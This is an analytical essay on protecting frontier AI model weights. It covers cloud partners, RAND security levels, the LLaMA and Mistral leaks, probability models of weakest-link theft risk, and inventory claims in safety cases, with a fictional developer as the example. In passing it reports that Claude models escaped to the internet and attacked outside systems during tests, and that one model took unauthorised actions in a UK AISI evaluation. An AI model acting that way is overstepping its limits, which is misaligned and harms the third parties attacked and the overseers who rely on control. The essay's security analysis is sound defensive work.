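Serving software loads the weights into the chips' memory when it starts and keeps them there unchanged while it answers possibly millions of requests. The software has to read every weight, but the engineers who maintain it don't need to. RAND (2024) gives this as a reason weights are easier to secure than a model's architecture, which many engineers have to know. Most people who work with the weights never need free access to the whole file, so a developer can put it behind an interface that resists copying.

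This is harder to arrange at a cloud partner, which owns the servers and switches and may have other customers on the same network. One partial remedy is confidential computing, a set of hardware features that prevent a machine's owner from accessing a customer's program. It encrypts data moving between the main processor and the AI chips, but the weights stay unencrypted in the chips' memory, and a single machine without the feature breaks the protection. According to *CloakLM*, confidential computing slows responses by roughly 10% to 20%, and most services run without it.

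Research clusters are the hardest to put behind a restrictive interface, because researchers change and inspect the weights. On the web page for its scaling policy, Anthropic (2026) describes plans from October 2024 to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights. Anyone who still needed direct access would get it temporarily, after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval.

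Governments sometimes need a model on networks that the developer cannot reach. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists Claude Gov, a group of models with extra training for national security work. These models refuse fewer requests in that field and run on AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users must have at least a Secret clearance and work from accredited networks, and Anthropic does not currently monitor what they do with the models. In January 2025, OpenAI announced a similar agreement to deploy one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A nuclear weapons laboratory is probably better guarded than a commercial data centre, but the developer has to rely on the laboratory to notice if someone copies the weights.

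### Partners and internal copies in 2026

The February report also lists Anthropic's models, grouped by properties that affect risk, such as usage and capability, and notes where each group is available. Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, was available through Anthropic's own service and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The list covers models that Anthropic serves, so it does not show where the company keeps backups or idle checkpoints.

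In February, none of Anthropic's internal models was more capable than Opus 4.6. But Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August the company had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release. A copy on a research system can therefore be worth more to a thief than anything a cloud partner holds.

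The February report lists ten controls that protect the weights of Anthropic's more dangerous models. They include:

- limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which make it slower and more conspicuous to copy several terabytes
- approval by a second employee before anyone gets access to weights
- cloud settings that prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter
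- rejection of sensitive operations that come from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials.

Anthropic designed these controls to stop most attackers outside governments, and says that defending against state programmes that target it specifically, or against sophisticated insiders, would take more investment than it has yet made. The company repeated the list in its August risk report. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version without saying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether, for example, the limit on outgoing data applies equally at every partner.

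The August report gives some reason to doubt that it does. According to ai.rud.is's summary, Anthropic's attack surface grows as the company adds computing capacity at providers whose security varies in maturity. The company also expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it closes other routes to its models' capabilities, such as distillation through its service.

The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a company's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. It concludes that Anthropic had probably broken a promise to withstand corporate spies, because that promise should cover spies at the companies that host its weights. Anthropic staff dispute this. Part of the disagreement is over who counts as an insider. The February report defines sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process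 weights or can request temporary access. If a cloud company's engineers and executives fit that definition, the controls don't have to stop them; otherwise, the controls have to work against people whose company owns the building. A safety case should specify whether each partner's staff count as insiders, because that changes how many people the security argument covers.

Partners also make their own security claims. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* promises "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights" on the system behind the company's Bedrock service. A reviewer would need to see audit results or tests by an independent attack team before giving that statement much weight.

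### RAND's levels and its advice about copies

RAND's 2024 report is the main public attempt to grade the protection of weights. It drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The report defines five security levels, each a set of measures that a developer should have in place. Level 3, for example, includes interfaces that resist copying. RAND later adapted these levels in its work on algorithmic secrets.

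The levels describe the protection of a system, and different holders may keep copies of the weights on systems at different levels. If the main cluster meets level 4 but a partner with the same weights meets level 2, a safety case that describes the weights as protected at level 4 would be misleading. The simplest accurate summary is the lowest level of any system that holds a complete copy.

RAND also advised developers to centralise all copies of their weights on a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems. Commercial pressure encourages developers to spread copies more widely, because customers want models in the cloud they already use and a developer short of chips will rent them wherever it can. RAND recognised part of this difficulty by assuming that models must stay online and highly available, which limits how far a company can isolate them.

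### Leaks and thefts on record

In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. In January 2024, a quantized copy of a Mistral model appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it.

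These were leaks, in which someone passes on a copy that the developer chose to share, rather than thefts, in which someone takes a copy without permission. Both give the public the same weights, but they call for different defences. Limits on outgoing data at Mistral's data centre would not have stopped the customer's employee, because Mistral had already sent the customer the file. Mistral could have prevented that leak only by sharing fewer copies or by giving the customer remote access to the model instead of a copy.

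Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. In the intrusion that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, contractors gained use of Mythos Preview but not its weights. The public record probably undercounts thefts. Leaks become known because someone posts the file, whereas a state or rival company that stole weights would want to keep them to itself. The developer might never notice the theft, or might notice and not announce it. The two leaks therefore show that trusted recipients can lose weights, but the lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of how often outsiders have taken them.

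### How much of the risk comes from the worst copy?

The forum post treats security as a chain that is as strong as its weakest link. A small calculation shows when that is a good approximation. Suppose three holders each have a copy of the same weights, and holder *i* has a chance *pᵢ* of losing its copy within a year. If the losses are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets out is

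P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃).

Suppose the chances are 1%, 1% and 10%. These figures and all the probabilities that follow are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

| Change | Chance of losing at least one copy |
|---|---|
| None | 11.8% |
| Halve the chance at the weakest holder | 6.9% |
| Halve the chance at both stronger holders | 10.9% |
| Remove the weakest holder's copy | 2.0% |
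| Remove both stronger holders' copies | 10.0% |

The weakest copy accounts for most of the total risk. Even if a developer spent its whole budget making its own two excellent data centres perfectly secure, it would still face a 10% risk from the partner's copy.

The weakest holder matters more mainly because its chance of compromise can be cut by ten percentage points, while each of the others' can be cut by only one. Cutting the weakest holder's chance by one point lowers the total by 0.98 points, only slightly more than the 0.89 points from the same cut at a stronger holder.

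When many holders have copies, their small risks add up. Fifty copies with a 0.5% chance each give

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%.

Each of these fifty holders is twice as safe as the best holder in the earlier example, yet the total exposure is nearly double. Reviewers who checked each holder against a minimum standard would pass all fifty and miss the higher total.

The *n* in the calculation is the number of places that could fail separately. A thousand servers in one hall, with the same administrators, locks and software, are closer to one such place than to a thousand, because almost anything that exposes one server exposes the rest.

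The copies also have to give a thief roughly the same capability. A weakly protected copy of a harmless model adds nothing to the exposure, and a copy of the strongest internal model could be the larger danger even if it is slightly better protected. The developer therefore has to calculate the sum separately for each set of artifacts that passes the capability test.

### Shared credentials, staff and suppliers

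Holders that look separate may depend on the same administrator account, contractor or software. However they are connected, the chance that at least one is compromised can't be lower than the largest individual chance or higher than the sum of them all. With chances of 1%, 1% and 10%, the total is between 10% and 12%. With fifty copies at 0.5% each, it is between 0.5% and 25%, so the assumption of independence matters far more when there are many copies.

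Suppose the only way to steal any of the fifty copies is through one administrator account, which has a 0.5% chance of being compromised. A thief then gets all fifty copies or none, so the total chance of theft is 0.5%, the bottom of that range, instead of 22%. Sharing the account reduces the risk because fifty identical copies are no more useful to a thief than one.

In practice, sharing usually raises each holder's chance of theft as well. If the three original holders also share an administrator account that carries a 3% chance of theft, the total rises from 11.8% to 14.4%. Better security at the three sites can't bring the total below 3%, because a thief who uses the account doesn't have to defeat it. Assessors who examine each site separately could overlook the account, since it belongs to none of them.

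A recent example of a shared supplier involves evaluations, though no one took any weights. Several Claude models reached the open internet during tests and attacked outside systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that the same third-party partner had built the evaluations in all four incidents. Someone who had treated the four tests as independent would have badly underestimated the chance that several would fail.

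Shared access raises the risk of theft most when a thief needs two artifacts that are meant to be kept apart. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of getting an encrypted copy of the weights and a 1% chance of getting the key. If different people guard them on different systems, the chance of losing both is 0.1%. If everyone who can reach the key can also reach the file, that chance rises to as much as 1%, ten times higher. When each copy is sufficient alone, a connection between holders can only lower the overall chance of theft, as long as the chance of losing each copy stays the same.

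### Attackers who choose their target

The calculations so far treat each holder's loss as a separate accident, but a capable thief looks for the easiest target. Suppose a single attacker can make one attempt a year, and the percentages now mean the chance that an attempt on each holder succeeds. An attacker who can tell which holder is weakest will attack that one and succeed 10% of the time. Halving the risk at the other two holders doesn't lower his chance of success, because he wouldn't have attacked them anyway.

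Against this attacker, the overall exposure is exactly that of the least protected copy, so improving that copy's protection helps only until another copy becomes the weakest. If the developer reduces the partner's risk of theft from 10% to 0.5%, the attacker targets one of the holders at 1% instead, and the overall risk is 1%. To reduce it further, the developer has to improve protection at all three.

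The number of copies still matters, because the weakest of many holders is likely to be worse protected than the weakest of a few. Suppose one holder in twenty has a serious mistake in its setup, such as an old account that nobody closed. With three holders, the chance that at least one has such a mistake is 14%. With fifty, it is 92%, and a patient attacker may find the mistake before the developer does.

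Real attackers fall between these cases. Several groups may try at once, or one group may move on to another holder after failing, which brings the risk closer to the independent sum. The chance of an accidental leak like LLaMA's or Mistral's grows with the number of people and companies that have the file, and doesn't depend on anyone searching for the weakest target. The weakest-link argument therefore fits deliberate theft best, and the number of copies is a better guide to leaks.

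### Strengthening the weakest holder or removing copies

The table compares these remedies for a developer with one holder at 10% and fifty at 0.5%. The last column is for an attacker who makes one attempt on the easiest target.

| Remedy | Independent losses | One attempt on the easiest target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 10% |
| Halve the chance at the weakest holder | 26.1% | 5% |
| Remove the weakest holder's copy | 22.2% | 0.5% |
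| Remove 25 of the fifty stronger holders' copies | 20.6% | 10% |
| Remove 40 of the fifty | 14.4% | 10% |

If losses are independent, removing half of the well-protected copies reduces the risk more than removing the worst-protected one. But removing well-protected copies does nothing against an attacker who chooses which copy to steal, as long as the weak copy remains. The developer can't know which assumption is closer to the truth, so it makes sense to deal with the weakest holder first and then reduce the number of copies.

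Strengthening a partner's security is slow because the developer can't do the work itself. It has to write requirements into a contract, pay for changes to the partner's data centre and send auditors to check them. A large cloud company may refuse to let a customer inspect everything, and the added protection can slow the service, as confidential computing does. Some measures are cheaper. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included decoys, such as fake model weights, that set off an alarm when someone accesses them. A developer could place similar files on its partners' systems, though they help only if someone responds before the copying ends.

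Removing copies also has costs, which depend on the holder:

- With fewer serving sites, requests travel farther, and a failure at one site affects more customers. The developer also gives up the chips there, which may be the only ones available.
- Leaving a partner's cloud means losing customers who can't or won't send their data elsewhere.
- Researchers who lose their own copies have to wait for access to a central system, and some experiments become impractical.
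- If an evaluator's test requires fine-tuning, the developer can run the training on its own machines, but the evaluator then has to trust that the developer ran it properly.

If a fire or fault has a 1% chance of destroying each backup, and these losses are independent, the chance of losing every backup is 0.01% with two and 0.0001% with three. The third backup adds almost no protection against data loss, but a thief who stole it would get as much as from either of the others. The developer could keep two encrypted backups and store their keys elsewhere, under different staff.

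A developer serving a closed government network may have to put a copy of the model on that network, but it can still choose which model to send. In February, the most capable base for Claude Gov was Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the strongest model on commercial services was Opus 4.6. Sending a weaker model limits what a thief could gain, but it is also less useful to the government.

Neither remedy does much to protect a model on users' own phones or laptops. Owners can study their devices for as long as they like, and the developer can't reduce millions of copies to a few. A developer should treat those weights as public from the day it ships them, and ship only models that fail the capability test.

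When a holder gives up its copy, the developer needs evidence that the file is gone from temporary storage and backups as well as from the serving machines, because the holder can delete the copy it knows about and still have another in a backup.

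## Writing the inventory into a safety case

A developer can start a safety case from a published template, but the existing templates give little help with weight security. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines an argument that a model is not capable enough to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. It divides the risk into scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a method and a target. For each scenario, the developer chooses tasks to test the model on, such as finding a flaw in a program, and a score that the model must not exceed. None of the template's claims concerns stolen weights or other versions of the model.

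An inability argument mostly still holds after a theft, but this one also relies on the developer's control of the model. If monitoring reveals a new kind of attack, the developer has to revise the safety case and, in an emergency, take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues note that this doesn't work for an open-source system, because other people can copy and redistribute it. It doesn't work for a stolen copy either, for the same reason.

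The example by Clymer and colleagues depends much more on weight security, because their assistant is dangerous without its safeguards. One of the example's main claims is that the safeguards will stay in place throughout the deployment. The evidence for this claim is the developer's own procedures and a judgement that outsiders are unlikely to remove the safeguards. It doesn't identify the copies of the weights that an outsider might take. With daily retraining, a year of service would produce 365 dangerous sets of weights.

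*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which criticises AI safety cases from the standpoint of established safety engineering, partly explains this gap by noting that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields. Its worked example covers weapons-related capabilities and models that hide their aims, but not theft. The paper also argues that a safety case should cover a system from the start of development until its retirement, whereas most AI examples focus on the decision to deploy. This longer time span suits an inventory of artifacts, since many dangerous files exist before a release and remain after the product is shut down.

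The list of models in Anthropic's February risk report comes closer to a real inventory, but it has no column for storage or security. A single row covers models fine-tuned by Anthropic or its customers, with their capabilities listed as "presumably similar to underlying base models" and their alignment as "not evaluated". That may be enough while the strongest base model in the row is Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic does not place under its stronger protections, but not if customers could fine-tune a model with capabilities above a dangerous threshold.

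### Four claims about the artifacts

In the framework of Clymer and colleagues, an argument about theft fits under the claim that safeguards will stay in place. Goemans and colleagues use the Claims Arguments Evidence notation, in which a developer breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them directly. They also record "defeaters", or reasons a claim might fail. For theft, the broad claim is that no attacker of the kinds the case covers will obtain what they need to run a dangerous model outside the developer's safeguards. Four narrower claims support it.

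| Claim | Main evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Listing: every artifact that passes the capability test is on the list, with all its holders | Storage scans and records of descent | A copy sits on a system that nobody scanned |
| Protection: every listed artifact has the required security at every holder | Access logs, audits and attack tests | The attacker is stronger than the required level assumes |
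| Exclusion: every artifact left off the list fails the capability test, alone and in combination | Tests of the artifact after further training or repair | The thief has better data than the testers |
| Change: the list stays correct as files appear, move and disappear | Automatic registration, deletion records and review triggers | Someone makes a copy by hand |

A storage scan searches disks and cloud accounts for files that could contain weights. A lineage record lists each model's parent and the operation used to derive the model from that parent, such as quantization or fine-tuning. Access logs record who read a file and how much they copied.

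Nobody can prove that the inventory is complete. Goemans and colleagues have a similar problem with their lists of risks and sources of error, and they leave several claims of completeness as assumptions. They describe this kind of uncertainty as perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. Completeness is easier to assess for files than for risks, because a developer has a finite number of disks and can estimate how many copies its searches missed.

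One way is to compare two independent searches. If they find *n₁* and *n₂* copies, and *m* copies appear in both results, the estimated total is

N = n₁ · n₂ / m.

Suppose a storage scan finds 60 copies, the records of descent list 55, and 50 appear in both. The estimated total is 60 × 55 / 50 = 66 copies. The two searches together found 65, so about one copy is missing from the inventory. The true number may be higher, because neither search would find an unrecorded copy on a disconnected drive.

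The security team can also plant 60 harmless test files and check whether the scan finds them. A scan that misses one file in twenty on average would find all 60 only about 5% of the time.

Both methods work only if the searches can fail independently. According to The Next Web, the flag that turned off Anthropic's biological filters for contractors also turned off logging, so a log review could not have revealed the problem. Similarly, if the storage scan takes its list of disks from the system that keeps the lineage records, one missing entry can hide a copy from both the scan and a search of those records.

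The listing claim should therefore state how the developer searched and how many copies it expects to have missed. This also addresses a weakness that Goemans and colleagues acknowledge in their template, which treats every claim as true or false. They suggest attaching probabilities instead.

The protection claim has to name the attackers it covers. Anthropic's February report, for example, excludes targeted state programmes, sophisticated insiders and about ten non-state groups with resources comparable to a state's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the strongest attackers, so a claim to cover every attacker would probably be false. In established safety engineering, a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. A safety case for a closed model could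 name the person who accepts the risk of theft by a state.

### A fictional developer

Alder, a fictional company, sells access to a model that is dangerous without its safeguards. On the scale used earlier, the threshold is 70, and someone using only public resources can score 40. Alder excludes an artifact only if a thief could score no higher than 65 with it, which leaves a margin of five points. Every protected artifact needs RAND's security level 3. The scores below are the highest a thief could achieve within the chosen budget.

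| Artifact | Classification | Holder | Required protection | Evidence | Review trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit release | Protected (76) | Two cloud companies | Level 3 at both | Access logs, audit of each cloud | New cloud, region or version |
| Pretraining checkpoints 1–20 | Excluded (61 at most) | Research cluster | Ordinary company security | Tests after completing their training | Better training methods or cheaper chips |
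| Pretraining checkpoints 21–40 | Protected (66 to 77) | Research cluster | Level 3 | Access logs, records of descent | Any new checkpoint |
| Helpful-only model | Protected (80) | Outside evaluator | Level 3 | Audit of the evaluator | End of the tests |
| 3,000 customer adapters | Excluded (64 at most) | Alder's serving systems | Ordinary company security | Tests of specialist adapters | New customer in biology or cybersecurity |
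| 15 merged copies | Protected (76 or more) | One of the clouds | Level 3 | Access logs, records of descent | New merge, or a customer leaving |
| Distilled model | Excluded (52) | Customers' phones | None possible after release | Test after fine-tuning | Before each update |
| Secret training recipe | Separate, time-limited claim | Twelve researchers and a code store | Access only for those who need it | Tests on open models, estimate of the time to build a model | Every five months, or a stronger open model |

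A thief with the release doesn't need an adapter, since the release passes the test by itself. But an adapter might make an excluded checkpoint dangerous, so Alder finishes training the excluded checkpoints and then applies the 40 adapters that customers in biology and cybersecurity trained. The best combination scores 64.

Alder would do better to choose which of the other 2,960 adapters to test by the customer's field and training data than to rely on a random sample. If five of them were dangerous, a random sample of 300 would miss all five about 59% of the time. Alder should still use the random sample to check whether the screening works.

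The distilled model is safe to ship, but once it is on customers' phones it counts as a public resource. The score that a thief can reach without stealing anything then rises from 40 to 52. Alder has to repeat its tests of excluded artifacts whenever one of its releases improves what the public can use.

The records of descent also show that Alder's engineers made the 4-bit release from a 16-bit model that has no row in the table. It isn't one of the 40 checkpoints, because those all come from pretraining. Alder has deletion records for the intermediate files from post-training but none for the 16-bit original, and a scan finds it on a backup server. Alder adds it to the list as the 38th protected artifact.

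### The copy that breaks the case

Suppose every holder meets level 3 except the evaluator, which wanted to fine-tune the helpful-only model and keeps it on a level 2 server. The protection claim is then false, however good the security is in both clouds.

Alder could pay to improve the evaluator's security. The evaluator would disconnect the server from the internet, require two people to approve access, and let an independent team try to steal the weights. It might also use hardware that restricts what anyone can do with the weights. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that secure hardware custody could make misuse of weights substantially harder, though it is not a complete solution. These changes could take months, and the safety case would not hold until the evaluator passed an audit.

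Alternatively, the evaluator could delete its copy and run the tests, including any fine-tuning, on Alder's machines. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes eliminating a hazard as the first line of defence, ahead of reducing its risk, so Alder should consider this option first. If the evaluator keeps backups for 90 days, the copy stays on the list until the last backup expires and Alder has the deletion records.

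Suppose the clouds and Alder's own systems each have a 1% chance of losing a copy in a year and the evaluator has a 10% chance, all independent. Raising the evaluator to the standard of the others would reduce the chance of losing at least one copy from 12.7% to 3.9%, and removing its copy would reduce it to 3.0%. The two repairs reduce the risk by similar amounts, but Alder can remove the copy much sooner.

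Even with remote access, Alder's agreement with the evaluator has to specify which systems the helpful-only model can reach, as well as who can use it. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic, the model was running without cyber safeguards, and the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

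Neither repair can undo an earlier theft. If the evaluator held the file at level 2 for six weeks, the 10% annual risk implies about a 1.2% chance that someone stole it then. Alder's risk owner has to record that chance, check the evaluator's logs for signs of copying, and decide whether the service can continue.

### Three rules for drawing up the list

Alder could name each protected file, protect everything descended from its training run, or protect every file above a capability score. The table shows how each rule would work for the 38 artifacts that need protection. It assumes that Alder names its files at launch and makes the helpful-only model and the merged copies later. For the capability rule, it also assumes that Alder tests each file as stored, after removing any refusals but without finishing its training.

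| Rule | Protected artifacts listed | Protected artifacts missed | Listed unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name each file | 22 | 16 | 0 |
| Everything descended from the run | 38 | 0 | 3,021 |
| Every file above a capability score | 18 | 20 | 0 |

A list of named files goes out of date when an engineer makes another copy. It would cover the release, the 16-bit original and the late checkpoints, but miss the helpful-only model and all 15 merged copies.

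Protecting all descendants avoids this problem because a new copy has the same status as its parent as soon as it exists. But the rule also covers the early checkpoints, the adapters and the distilled model, which fail the capability test. It can't cover the training recipe, an encryption key or a collection of dangerous documents, because none of them descends from a model. The rule also depends on accurate records. If a researcher copies a file by hand and renames it, the record of its parent may disappear.

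A capability score relates most directly to the danger, but a rule based on one can't apply until someone runs the test. The rule would miss all 20 late checkpoints, which would score poorly as stored because they have had no post-training. It would also miss a key, which has no score.

Alder should protect every descendant by default, allow exclusions based on tests, and add the recipe, keys and sensitive datasets by name. An error in the records is then more likely to protect a harmless file than to expose a dangerous one, at least when the file's parent is known. Alder should also protect files with no known parent until someone identifies them.

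### Exclusions, new versions and deletions

Each exclusion is a small inability case, and the template by Goemans and colleagues suits it well. The developer states how a thief might use the artifact, chooses tasks that represent that use, and shows that the artifact stays below the threshold even after thorough prompting, fine-tuning and added tools. The template also lists relevant defeaters, including that commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly and that a state might have better training data than the evaluators. Goemans and colleagues recommend outside review of the tasks and cautious thresholds.

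An exclusion should list the tested file, the thief's budget, the combinations the testers tried, and the date the result expires. Excluded files still need ordinary security, in case a later test shows that one is dangerous.

A model made from another artifact is protected by default, even if that artifact was excluded, because further training may have made the model more capable. If Alder fine-tunes checkpoint 15, which was excluded, the result is protected until it passes its own exclusion test. This default means a developer that retrains an assistant every day doesn't have to decide each day whether to protect the new version. If Alder keeps only the past week's versions, it has seven to protect rather than the 365 it would accumulate in a year.

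A change of scope also requires a review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report makes claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither the report nor METR's review applies to Claude Mythos Preview. A closed developer's inventory needs an entry for a stronger model before any release, because the model's late checkpoints may already be dangerous. Reviewing the inventory only at product launches would miss a model the developer doesn't plan to sell, such as the internal Anthropic model Axios described.

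The threshold can also change. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report narrowed its definition for novel biological weapons to cover only models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. A narrower definition could remove artifacts from the protected set even if the files and the thief's resources stay the same. A developer that changes its threshold should therefore publish the reason and classify its artifacts under the old and new definitions.

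### The cost to researchers

Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, considers lost speed a bigger drawback of strict security than the money spent on staff and equipment. If fewer employees can access the weights, fewer can contribute to some projects. Dividing research into compartments means fewer people can spot a mistake or suggest an improvement. Writing in 2025, he estimated that no company led the main area of competition by more than a few months, so a measure that halved the speed of research would be untenable. Researchers might also leave for a less restrictive competitor.

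Brundage nevertheless thinks developers can protect their most important weights. Like RAND, he points out that few uses of a model require direct access to the weights. Employees could query or fine-tune a model through a secure interface. Moving the weights out of a data centre would need approval from several parties. The company could choose stricter settings for more sensitive models. He also wants governments and philanthropists to fund shared tools, such as open-source designs for these interfaces, so that no company has to bear the whole cost.

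The capability test supports strict protection for only some artifacts. Alder needs level 3 for 38 artifacts, compared with 3,059 if it protected every descendant of its training run. It could reduce the 38 to six by keeping only the latest three checkpoints and replacing its 15 customers' merged models with adapters. The six would be the release, the 16-bit original, the helpful-only model and the three checkpoints. Researchers would lose 17 late checkpoints, which might matter to a team studying how abilities develop, but most of the company would notice little difference.

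Brundage's argument is weaker for researchers who study a model's internal workings, because they need to examine its weights. They could work on early checkpoints or open models where possible, and use a closed cluster when they need the full model. He also expects protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets to be too expensive. Even if he is right, the few secrets that could quickly make a downloadable model dangerous are still worth protecting.

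British safety regulation requires a risk owner to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The owner can stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. By that standard, Alder would find it hard to justify leaving a helpful-only model on the evaluator's server, because remote testing would make that copy unnecessary at modest cost. Alder could more easily justify keeping its research cluster open, even if closing it would protect early checkpoints that had failed the capability test.

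### How much of the list to publish

An attacker could use a complete inventory to find the least protected copy. Anthropic's February report omits one entire appendix and parts of others for public safety reasons. Alder could publish its four claims, its rules for exclusion, the number of artifacts in each class and the kinds of attacker it does not cover. It would give only reviewers the names of holders, the location of keys and the results of security tests.

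Outsiders then have to trust the reviewers, who need access to the withheld material and the freedom to criticise it. Anthropic showed METR and an internal review team the text redacted from its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) and asked them whether the redactions were appropriate. METR also saw five passages missing from the public version of the February 2026 report. It still concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and published its reasons.

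To check the listing claim, a reviewer with Alder's unredacted inventory should also run a separate scan of some randomly chosen storage systems and compare the results with the list. The reviewer could then publish how many unlisted copies the scan found without revealing where they were.
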